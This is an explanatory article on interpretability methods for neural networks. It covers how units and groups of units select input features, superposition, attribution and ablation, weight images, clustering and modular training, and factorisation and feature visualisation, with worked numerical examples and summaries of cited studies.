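# Visualising which input features groups of units select in a neural network, and what this shows about the model's reasoning

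## What it means for a group of units to select input features

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The operations are arranged in layers, each made up of many small elements called units. The numbers inside the network are not set by hand but adjusted gradually by training until the outputs are mostly right. As Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes, researchers therefore know exactly what mathematics each unit of the trained network performs, but not why it produces the network's behaviour.

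Pictures are among the oldest tools in interpretability. A researcher picks a unit, or a group of units, works out which parts of the input matter to it, and draws them. Suppose the drawing shows a floppy ear, and the network has just labelled a photograph "labrador retriever". Whether the drawing supports the conclusion that the network found the ear and inferred the dog from it depends on what it means for units to "select" an ear. Explaining that takes a little arithmetic.

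### One layer, worked by hand

A layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is a table of weights with one row for each unit, and b is a list of biases, one for each unit. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. So each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds its bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. These outputs, h, are the activations, and the next layer takes them as its x.

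Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with three units, no biases and the input x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). With the units labelled A, B and C, it works out like this:

| Unit | Weights on the three inputs | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34, −0.02, 1.01 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| B | −1.22, −0.03, 3.05 | 1.574 | 1.574 |
| C | −3.33, −4.50, −0.92 | −3.018 | 0 |

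A bias works as a threshold. With a bias of −1, unit A would not activate on this input, and unit B's activation would drop to 0.574.

ReLU acts on each unit separately, which is the main reason to take single units seriously. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that this kind of operation gives the layer a privileged basis. Without it, one could apply any invertible transformation to the activations, reverse it in the next layer's weights, and have a network that computes the same function with entirely different units.

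Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a layer applies each of its small detectors at every position of the image. Each detector's activations form a map called a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures a layer as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for the channel. Some researchers reserve "neuron" for one position within a channel. Here, "unit" means a whole channel in a convolutional network and a single neuron in other networks. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run the same layers on each token, so a unit has one activation per token. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, and some multiply the result by another weighted sum, but their units still apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of inputs.

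### Wiring, response and effect

Now let the next layer combine the three activations into a single score, y = 2A − B + 5C. For the input above, y = 1.332 − 1.574 + 0 = −0.242. When looking at a picture of a unit in this network, one can easily confuse three properties: its wiring (which inputs feed it and with what weights), its response (which inputs make it active) and its effect (how its activity changes the score).

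Unit C has the strongest connection in the layer, a weight of −4.50 on the second input, so a drawing of its weights would show that input standing out. But if x comes from an earlier ReLU layer, its values are never negative, so C's sum is never positive and C outputs zero for every input to the network. C's large weight of 5 in the score therefore has no effect.

Unit B can mislead in a different way. Both its wiring and its response show that the third input drives it strongly, so a drawing of B that showed the third input would be right. But B enters the score with a minus sign, so anyone who took the drawing as a reason for a high score would have the direction of the effect backwards.

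An input feature is a part or property of the input, such as a pixel, an ear or a word. A unit selects an input feature by wiring when its weights make its summed input depend on that feature, and by response when its activation changes with that feature on inputs that actually occur. "Selection" here covers both, but not the effects of the unit's activation. Researchers study response by collecting real inputs that excite the unit, or by activation maximisation, which means optimising an artificial input to activate the unit as strongly as possible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, draws much the same distinction: a description of a component can give the causes of its activation, the consequences, or preferably both.

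### Why researchers look at groups

Groups of units are worth studying because a unit does not always select a single recognisable thing, and some recognisable things do not correspond to a single unit.

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated input features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe the standard example, a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they obtained by activation maximisation contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, which suggests that the unit is not responding to some subtle visual property they share. Polysemantic units also make connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

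Several units may also respond to nearly the same thing. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports multiple floppy-ear detectors in GoogLeNet, which respond to slightly different ear droop, ear length and surroundings. Curve detectors form families too, in which each unit responds to curves at a different angle and together the units cover all orientations.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, put numbers on both patterns. They ran an older image classifier, AlexNet, on a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each concept they found the best single channel in a layer, then fitted a weighted combination of all the layer's channels, and compared the two on images held back from the fitting. In the last convolutional layer the combination did at least as well as the best channel for 75.7% of concepts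 when the task was to mark the concept's pixels, and for 88.1% when the task was only to tell whether the concept was present. On the presence task, accuracy for most categories of concept levelled off at about 50 channels. (The exceptions were mostly concepts with few example images or very small objects, where the fitting itself went wrong.)

Fong and Vedaldi also found that many concepts shared the same best channel. On the pixel task, around 15% of the first layer's channels were each the best channel for 20 or more concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable because there were 10.7 concepts for every channel in that layer, but an even division would have given each channel only about 11. In the later layers, a substantial fraction of the channels were not the best for any concept. These results are evidence about how the channels respond to concepts. They chose the combining weights to fit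 human labels, and it would take further work to show that the network's own later layers combine the channels in the same way.

A group can be a set of units in one layer or a weighted combination of them, such as 0.8A + 0.6B, where A and B are the activations of two units. A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a weighted combination defines a direction in that space. A learned feature is a direction that an analysis method treats as representing one thing. A single unit corresponds to a direction along one axis.

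Single units may still be useful for analysis, even in language models, where Elhage and colleagues thought units rarely match a clean feature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects ("The parents are", "The parent is"). About 200 units were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. That is about as compact as an account built from the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of directions, few of them active at once. However, each of the 200 units may well also respond to many things unrelated to grammar, so the units may not match clean features.

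### Superposition as one explanation of polysemantic units

The superposition hypothesis is the leading explanation for why training would produce a unit that responds to both cats and cars. It holds that a layer represents more learned features than it has units, by using directions that are not quite at right angles to one another. A space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. Using almost orthogonal directions causes interference, meaning that activating one learned feature looks like slightly activating others.

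Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks. They trained each network to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and then reconstruct x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of weights and Wᵀ is that table with its rows and columns swapped. In one arrangement that training produced, two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension. For example, let W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is present, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the reconstruction is ReLU(0.8, −0.8) = (0.8, 0), which is perfect. If both are present, with values 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the reconstruction is (0.3, 0), which loses all of the second feature and most of the first.

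Storing extra features in overlapping directions helps only when the features rarely occur together, and the experiments fit this pattern. Given five features that were always present, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. Networks without the final ReLU never did this, because they could not filter out the interference.

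Something that looks similar happens in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Saving units is a better explanation for this than confusion, since a network that couldn't tell cars from dogs could not have produced the clean car unit. Photographs seldom activate both the car and dog features at once, and a later layer can separate them again.

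Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic units we observe, but there are others. For example, a layer of two units could have two learned features, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal and there are no more features than units, so there is no superposition, yet both units change with both features. The difference matters in practice because rotating the axes would separate these features perfectly, while no rotation can do so under superposition. A unit may also track one thing that the observer fails to recognise. To someone who had never studied thermodynamics, a unit that followed the entropy of a gas would seem to respond to two unrelated things, heat and the mixing of gases.

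Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise from the small networks to large ones. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or just useful to work with.

### Estimating and testing effects

A unit's wiring and response do not show its effect. One can estimate the effect from a single run of the network, or change something inside the network and observe the result.

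Attribution is the estimate. In its simplest form, the attribution of a unit is its activation multiplied by the gradient, that is, by the rate at which the output rises as the activation rises:

attribution of unit i = hᵢ × ∂y/∂hᵢ

For the score above, this gives 2 × 0.666 = 1.332 for unit A, −1.574 for unit B and 0 for unit C. The attribution of a group is the sum over its members. Because the score is a plain weighted sum, the three values add up to exactly −0.242, and each equals the score minus the score with that unit set to zero. Activations can also be compared with a value other than zero. For matched pairs of sentences, Arora and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the difference in activation between "The parents" and "The parent".

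The estimate can fail badly when there are nonlinear steps in between. For example, if the score passes through one more ReLU, −0.242 becomes 0. Small changes in A or B now leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and every unit gets an attribution of zero. Yet removing B would raise the output to 1.332. Sharkey and colleagues point out that gradient methods give a first-order approximation, which is sometimes poor. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* expresses more confidence in attribution between neighbouring layers, where the relation is close to linear, than across many layers.

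An intervention changes activations inside the network and measures what happens. Ablation removes a unit or group, and the result depends on the method. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which for unit B raises the original score by 1.574. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of inputs. If B's average were 1.4, the score would rise by only 0.174, because mean ablation removes only the difference between B's activation on this input and its average. Zero ablation is simpler, but it can put the network into states that never occur in normal use. Amplification strengthens a unit or group. For example, doubling A moves the score from −0.242 to 1.09.

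Feucht and Bau describe experiments of this kind from Bau's doctoral research. In a network that classifies scenes, one unit responds to snow, and setting it to zero lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, zeroing twenty units that respond to trees removed more than half of the tree pixels. Amplifying units for doors made the network draw extra doors, but only where a door made sense, and amplifying them by the same amount in the sky produced nothing. A unit's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, which a picture of the door units alone would not show.

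### What "the model's reasoning" means

Here, reasoning means the intermediate quantities that a network computes and the rule by which it combines them into an answer. The word does not imply conscious thought, and it does not refer to the step-by-step text that many language models write before they answer. According to research that Sharkey and colleagues cite, that text is not entirely faithful to the process that produces the answer.

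For example, suppose a language model is asked for the capital of the state that contains a certain city. It might first compute the state, an intermediate quantity, and then find that state's capital, or it might have stored a capital for each city and skip the state. Either way, the answer would be the same and some units would respond to the city's name, so knowing what those units select doesn't show which reasoning the model used. Arora and colleagues found small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that carry the step from city to state, and they could change the model's answer by changing those units' activations. This is evidence that this model computes the state first on this task.

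The rule may also be one that no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network, similar to a language model, that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had learned to use a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, where a person would add and carry. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

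## Groups found from the weights and shown as weight images

The most direct picture of a unit is its weight image, which shows its incoming weights arranged in the shape of the input and coloured by size and sign. This works for first-layer units whose inputs are pixels. For example, a unit connected to a 28 × 28 photograph has 784 weights, which form a 28 × 28 picture. Units in later layers receive the activations of other units instead of pixels, and a language model's first layer receives vectors that have no natural layout on a page.

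### Faces and digits

The university lecture *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018) uses a network that recognises six actors from 40 photographs of each. In the simplest version, each actor has one output unit connected directly to the pixels, and softmax turns the six outputs into probabilities. For an image x, each output unit computes the weighted sum w·x + b. Among all images of a given magnitude, w·x is largest when x is a positive multiple of w, so a photograph that resembles the weight image gets a high score.

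The condition on magnitude matters because a brighter image can produce a larger output than one that matches the weights better. With weights (1, 0), the image (1, 0) matches perfectly and gives 1, while the image (3, 4) matches less well but gives 3. Guerzhoy and Zhang therefore recommend standardising the inputs first.

Without a hidden layer, the weight images and biases describe the whole computation, but a single image can still mislead. Softmax depends only on the differences between outputs, so adding the same picture, such as a pair of spectacles, to all six weight images would not change any of the probabilities. Bright spectacles in Daniel Radcliffe's weight image count in his favour only to the extent that they are brighter than in the other five.

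Guerzhoy and Zhang then add a hidden layer of 300 units. Its weight images no longer have to resemble faces, and how a high value in a hidden unit affects the answer depends on that unit's connections to the output layer. Hidden units may pick out small pieces of an image. *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, a University of Toronto teaching slide, shows this for handwritten 2s, with positive weights in white and negative weights in black. Every unit connects to every pixel, but most learned local features, and adding a subset of these features reconstructs any handwritten 2 very accurately.

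### How the penalty in training changes the picture

Training often minimises the network's errors plus a penalty on its weights. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Suppose the second of two neighbouring pixels is always 0.9 times as bright as the first, and a unit's weights on them must satisfy w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1. The L2 penalty is smallest when the weights are about (0.55, 0.50), where it is 0.55, compared with 1 for the weights (1, 0). Under L1, (1, 0) has the smallest penalty, which is 1, while the spread-out pair has a penalty of 1.05.

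The L2 penalty tends to spread weight over pixels that vary together, so the images look smooth and smudged. The L1 penalty tends to put the weight on a few pixels and leave the rest at zero, so the images show specks on a flat background. Guerzhoy and Zhang show the 300 hidden units of the face network under each penalty.

The penalty has so much influence because the photographs leave the weights largely undetermined. The 240 photographs span at most 240 of the 784 dimensions of pixel space, so each hidden unit's weight image can change in at least 544 independent directions without changing the unit's response to any photograph. An L2 penalty shrinks the weight components in these directions towards zero. With plain gradient descent and no penalty, they keep their random values from before training and appear in the picture as noise. The smoothness of a weight image therefore depends partly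 on the penalty, and not only on what is needed to tell the actors apart.

### Clustering weight images that look alike

In *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018) sorted weight images automatically, because looking through hundreds of them one at a time is slow. Their main network was a deep belief network, in which each layer learns, without labels, to model the activity patterns of the layer below. Its hidden layers had 500, 500 and 2,000 units. They trained it on 60,000 handwritten digits.

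They call a weight image a receptive field, and they compared receptive fields by earth mover's distance. This measure treats each pixel's grey level as a pile of pebbles and finds the smallest total distance the pebbles of one image must travel to form the other. For example, if two strips of five pixels have one bright pixel each, the distance between the strips is 1 when the bright pixels are in first and second place, and 4 when they are in first and fifth. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would show both pairs as equally different. From these distances, an algorithm built a tree of similar images with at most 20 branches at its finest level.

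Samples from each cluster looked alike, both for the digits and for a second network that Testolin and colleagues trained on 80,000 patches of natural scenes. But the algorithm was optimising visual similarity, so this is weak evidence that the units in a cluster do the same job. Two units that detect the same thin stroke one pixel apart would probably end up in the same cluster, though a given stroke might activate only one of them. The images also don't show whether a weight is positive or negative, because the grey scale runs from the lowest weight (black) to the highest (white). A white pixel can therefore have a negative weight, which is a real possibility here because training on digits shifted the weights towards negative values overall.

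Testolin and colleagues then asked whether clusters of similar-looking units also had distinctive connections. After discarding weights below a threshold, they compared each cluster's average number of connections with the average total strength of those connections. The correlation was 0.56 in the first layer and −0.71 in the second, with no clear pattern across layers. They concede that analysing the clusters' connections "hardly gives clear explanations" of how the network works. They did find that many units in the third layer were redundant, with exactly the same receptive field, which they attribute to the layer having more units than it needed.

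The study is now mainly of historical interest. Later methods often group units by their activations rather than by the similarity of their weights, for instance by factorising the activations into a few recurring patterns.

### Multiplying weights to picture deeper units

A second-layer unit has no weights on pixels, so Testolin and colleagues tried to construct them by adding up the receptive fields of all the first-layer units, each multiplied by the second-layer unit's weight on that unit. For the third layer, they multiplied by one more table of weights. The deeper images looked more structured, and some resembled edges or whole digits.

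This would be exact if each layer only computed weighted sums. ReLU breaks it, as a network with three pixels and two hidden units shows:

h_A = ReLU(x₁ + x₃)
h_B = ReLU(x₂ − x₃)
y = h_A + h_B

The weight image of A is [1, 0, 1] and that of B is [0, 1, −1]. Both feed y with weight 1, so the multiplied picture is their sum, [1, 1, 0], and pixel 3 seems not to matter. For the input (0, 0, 1), A's sum is 1, so A outputs 1, and B's sum is −1, so B outputs 0. The score y is therefore 1, and it comes entirely from pixel 3, which is blank in the multiplied picture.

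Pixel 3 cancels out of the picture because A adds it and B subtracts it. In the network, the two contributions cancel only while both units are active. The correct picture depends on which units are active:

| Active units | Score | Correct picture |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | x₁ + x₂ | [1, 1, 0] |
| A only | x₁ + x₃ | [1, 0, 1] |
| B only | x₂ − x₃ | [0, 1, −1] |
| Neither | 0 | [0, 0, 0] |

If pixel values are never negative, the network simplifies to y = x₁ + max(x₂, x₃). Pixels 2 and 3 are interchangeable in this formula, but the image made by multiplying the weights gives one of them full weight and the other none.

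Larger networks have far more cases. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a ReLU network as a collection of linear functions, each valid in its own region of the input space. A layer of n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, so even 20 units could require about a million different pictures. For any single input, setting the weights of the inactive units to zero before multiplying gives the right picture, which is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. Testolin and colleagues' units used an S-shaped function instead of ReLU, which is not exactly linear anywhere, so their images for deeper layers are at best approximations.

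### Partitioning the weights as a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) also groups deeper units, but without translating their weights back into pixels. It treats the network as a graph. In a fully connected network, each pixel, unit and output is a node, and the weight of an edge is the absolute value of the network's weight between two nodes in neighbouring layers. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the filter that links two channels.

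The aim is to divide the nodes into groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. Filan and colleagues scored a division into groups X₁, …, X_k by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the total edge weights of the group's members. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

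In the three-pixel network above, all six edges have weight 1. If one group contains x₁, x₃ and A and the other contains x₂, B and y, two edges cross between them. Each group has a volume of 6, so the n-cut is 2/6 + 2/6, or about 0.67. Exchanging x₃ and y gives the same score, so the weights do not determine a single best division. Taking absolute values also discards the signs. If B computed ReLU(x₂ + x₃) instead, the graph and its groups would stay the same, but for non-negative pixels the network would compute x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃.

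Finding the best division exactly is impractical for large networks, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which gives each node coordinates from the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph and groups nodes that lie close together. They asked for 12 groups, so the n-cut could be at most 12. A few weights that are much larger than the rest can also produce a low n-cut, so they compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

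The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on pictures of digits and clothing. Before training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, and training lowered it in almost every condition. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also made the networks more clusterable than their shuffled copies. L1 and L2 penalties lowered the n-cut, at least until the researchers pruned small weights, but made the networks less clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. So the choice of penalty can affect how the weights are partitioned, as well as how a weight image looks.

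Six large convolutional networks that other researchers had trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions of themselves, but medium-sized convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, usually were not.

Filan and colleagues designed a task to test their suspicion that clusters come from parts of a network working independently. Each image showed two digits side by side. In one version, the digits were the same and the label was that digit. In the other, they could differ and the label was the last digit of their sum, so processing the two halves separately would help. Networks trained on the sums were more clusterable than those trained on the matching digits when each was compared with its shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. This fits their suspicion, but the clusters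 were found from the weights alone, and the comparison did not establish what any particular cluster did.

The same researchers, Casper, Hod and colleagues, pursued that question in a follow-up, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, which measured separately how well the graph divides into clusters and how specialised the clusters are. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange and colleagues (2022) found that methods that cluster units by upstream (input-side) information mostly agreed with one another, as did methods that use downstream (output-side) information. The two families agreed little with each other. Groups of units that seem natural based on what they select may therefore be the wrong groups for describing how the units affect the output.

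### Training networks to form separate modules

Networks can be trained to divide cleanly into groups. Golechha and colleagues measured separation as the share of a layer's squared weight that lies inside groups. When they divided an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 into two groups, the share was only 0.6, against 0.5 for a random division. They then rewarded a high share during training, usually with four groups. A small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) learned modular addition completely even with every component split into separate modules.

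They tested whether a module was sufficient for a task by leaving only that module active, and whether it was necessary by removing only that module. In the CIFAR-10 network, one module was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. However, in networks trained without the reward, the corresponding groups of units also specialised in particular classes. With Gemma on chemistry questions, they found hardly any specialisation in either version. In a modular version of GPT-2, no single module could produce the right prediction for 80% of the test cases.

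The training did make circuits smaller. A circuit is the part of the network that remains after pruning the connections a given label doesn't need. Circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had on average 61.25% more parameters than those in the modular one. Links between modules made up only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so removing them cannot by itself explain the difference.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, constrained how the network uses its modules but left the weights unconstrained. They divided a layer into four blocks of units and, for each image, let only the most active block pass its output on. Training rewarded having one clearly most active block for each image and using the blocks evenly across images. They did not use class labels to assign images to blocks.

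They compared this with ordinary training and with Golechha and colleagues' method on 100 classes of photographs, using two measures. The first was mutual information, which measures how much knowing the most active block helps predict the image's class, and its maximum with four blocks is 1.39. The second was an ablation gap. They removed a block, then subtracted the accuracy lost on other classes from the accuracy lost on the classes that mostly used that block. They measured this gap in the second and third fully connected layers.

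| Training method | Accuracy | Mutual information (layer 2) | Gap, layer 2 (points) | Gap, layer 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 | 10.58 | 6.77 |
| Clustered weights | 57.67% | 0.049 | 21.90 | 13.89 |
| Competing blocks | 57.84% | 0.649 | 10.99 | 18.15 |

Competition increased mutual information about eighteenfold with little loss of accuracy, and classes from the same broad category shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance. The ablation results were weaker. In layer 2, removing a competing block was hardly more selective than removing an arbitrary block of the ordinary network, and the selectivity gap for clustered weights was twice as large. Rossigneux and Haroun point out that the clustered network distributed its classes very unevenly over its blocks. This is a fair objection to treating its large gap as a success, but it doesn't change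 the comparison between competition and ordinary training. A block's activity can reveal a lot about the class even when the block isn't especially important for that class.

### Drawing the network as a spatial graph

Some researchers train the network so that a drawing of its weights is readable. Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced one such method in *Seeing is Believing* (2023). They gave each unit a position in space, penalised long connections, and swapped units during training when this would shorten the connections. *Growing Brains* (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves over time, and placed the hidden units on a 20 × 20 grid.

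*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) used a similar approach for small networks that choose moves in grid worlds. Its penalty on a weight w grows roughly as log(d|w| + 1), where d is the length of the connection. The logarithm favours a few strong connections more than L1 does. At d = 1, the penalty is 1.10 for one weight of 2 and 1.39 for two weights of 1, while the L1 penalty is 2 in both cases.

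As Soligo and colleagues increased the penalty, the drawings separated into modules that each linked the coordinates along one axis to the moves along that axis. They checked this by setting all of a module's parameters to −50, which in effect disabled it. In a three-dimensional world, disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In a two-dimensional world, where the agent had to reach one of two keys, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 95%. The separation was less clean in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%.

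Making the drawings readable reduced the networks' performance. By the time modules appeared, the average return, which here equals the success rate, had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in two worlds with moving obstacles and by 0.8% in the world with keys, but the networks had about 90% fewer parameters. The drawings also revealed a weakness in a network trained to play Pong. It had strong connections from the opponent's position, because the opponent it trained against always followed the ball. A different opponent could have defeated the network, so Soligo and colleagues retrained it without that input, with only a minor loss in performance.

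*Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) lays out its network drawings with an algorithm that simulates forces between units. All units repel one another, and large weights pull together the units they connect. Separate modules should drift apart, but they can become tangled early on and be unable to slide past each other, so two modules that share no connections may look like one.

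A stricter test compares the drawing with a computation that the researchers already know. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) does this for networks called LeWi, which learn positions for their units. It groups units that lie close together, then counts how many links between groups match links in the known computation and how many of the known links appear. Matching the groups to steps of the computation requires knowing those steps beforehand, so the scores measure agreement with a known answer, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from recovering an unknown one.

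### Modules that do not line up with units

All these methods assign whole units to groups, but a network can have separable parts that no such assignment reveals. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on eleven tasks and examined two of them, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In each network they looked for two parts such that removing either would harm performance on one task but not the other, and scored how well this worked.

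In networks with softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, dividing up whole units scored 0.59. In networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, this scored 0.00, and searching for a better assignment of units raised the score only to 0.08. When Saha and colleagues rotated the activation space, so that each part could be a set of directions instead of a set of units, the tanh score rose to 0.37. A more general linear transformation raised it to 0.47. They used the correct answers for both tasks to find these directions, but measured the effects of removing them on held-out data. The tanh networks therefore contained partly separable computations, although grouping their units had shown almost no sign of this.

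## Groups found from activations and shown as images

Researchers can also find groups by running a network on real images and looking for units that are active together. Unlike groups found from the weights, which reflect how units are connected, these groups reflect how units respond. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does this for GoogLeNet by splitting one layer's activations on one photograph into a few groups. It then maps where each group is active, draws an image of what each group responds to, and estimates how much each group contributed to a label.

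### Factorising one layer's activations

Flattening a convolutional layer's activations for one photograph gives a matrix A with one row per position and one column per channel. For example, a layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels gives a matrix with 196 rows and 512 columns, or about 100,000 numbers.

Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table by the product of two much smaller ones:

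A ≈ SC, where no entry of S or C is negative

With k groups, S has one row per position and k columns, and C has k rows and one column per channel. The algorithm looks for the S and C that minimise the sum of the squared differences between A and SC. With six groups, S and C together contain 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers, about 4% as many as A.

Here is a small case with four positions and three channels:

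| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. The rows of C are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and the columns of S are (1, 2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Position 2 is twice the first group, and position 4 is the sum of both groups, (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3).

Each column of S, arranged on the grid of positions, shows where one group is active. Each row of C gives a group's mix of channels, which is a direction in the layer's activation space. Channel 2 belongs to both groups. The sizes of the entries mean little on their own, because doubling a row of C and halving the matching column of S leaves the product unchanged.

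Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk used the same factorisation on sets of images in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018). They point out that flattening discards the arrangement of the positions, so shuffling the rows of A would not affect the result. If a group's map is a compact patch over a dog's head, it is compact because of the activations, not because the algorithm favours compact patches.

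The ban on negative entries suits ReLU networks, whose activations are never negative. It also makes NMF groups easier to read, because they can only be added together. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that allows negative entries, reconstructs A more accurately with the same number of groups, but it could describe a lone ear as a whole head minus the eyes and snout. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports, from experience, that NMF groups seem more independent and meaningful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared methods and also found NMF groups particularly interpretable, although NMF reconstructed the activations less well than PCA and was less sparse than k-means clustering, which assigns each item to a single cluster.

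*Archetypal SAE* (2025) treats clustering, NMF and sparse autoencoders as different ways to approximate activations with a dictionary of directions. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses semi-nonnegative factorisation where activations can be negative, as in vision transformers. This method allows negative entries in C but not in S.

Another way to group units is by the correlation between their responses. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues ran classifiers on 2,000 test images and computed the correlation r between every pair of units in a layer. They then drew each unit as a dot on a plane, with distances as close as possible to 1 − |r|. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the units that best distinguished 8s from other digits lay close together after training but not before. The formula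 ignores the sign of r, so correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 both give a distance of 0.1, and neighbouring dots may represent units that respond in opposite ways. Rauber and colleagues warn that projecting many dimensions onto two can create misleading patterns, and advise measuring the quality of a projection before relying on it.

### Drawing a group as an image

A row of C is a list of several hundred numbers, which nobody can read directly. Activation maximisation turns it into a picture by solving

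x* = argmax (v·h(x) − R(x))

Here x is a candidate image, h(x) is the layer's activations on it, v is the group's row of C, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, and x* is the image that maximises the expression in brackets. In practice, one starts from random noise, computes how the expression's value would change with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Setting v to 1 for one channel and 0 for the rest visualises a single unit.

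*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation with a simpler constraint, a fixed overall magnitude for x. For a first-layer unit, this gives the weight image. For a second-layer unit, the first adjustment to x is roughly in the direction of the image produced by multiplying the two layers' weights, provided the first-layer units are not saturated. But activation maximisation recomputes the direction at every step, so it can account for nonlinear behaviour that multiplying the weights ignores.

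Limiting magnitude is not enough for large image classifiers. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show that optimising without a further penalty produces noise and meaningless fine patterns that the network still responds to strongly. They consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. They do not fully understand the cause, but part of it seems to be that layers that skip or pool positions create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

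One form of the penalty R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The strip of pixels (0, 1, 0, 1) has a total variation of 3 and (0, 0, 1, 1) has 1, so if a group responds equally to both, the optimiser will produce the second. This penalty also discourages genuine fine detail, such as sharp edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes accumulate. For most of their pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%. They also changed how the optimiser represents the image, so that fine patterns built up more slowly.

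The most realistic pictures come from using a learned prior, which is a second model, trained on real images, that keeps the optimised picture close to them. It is then unclear which details come from the network under study and which come from the prior. Every choice of the regulariser R raises the same problem to a lesser degree, just as the training penalty partly determines how smooth a weight image looks.

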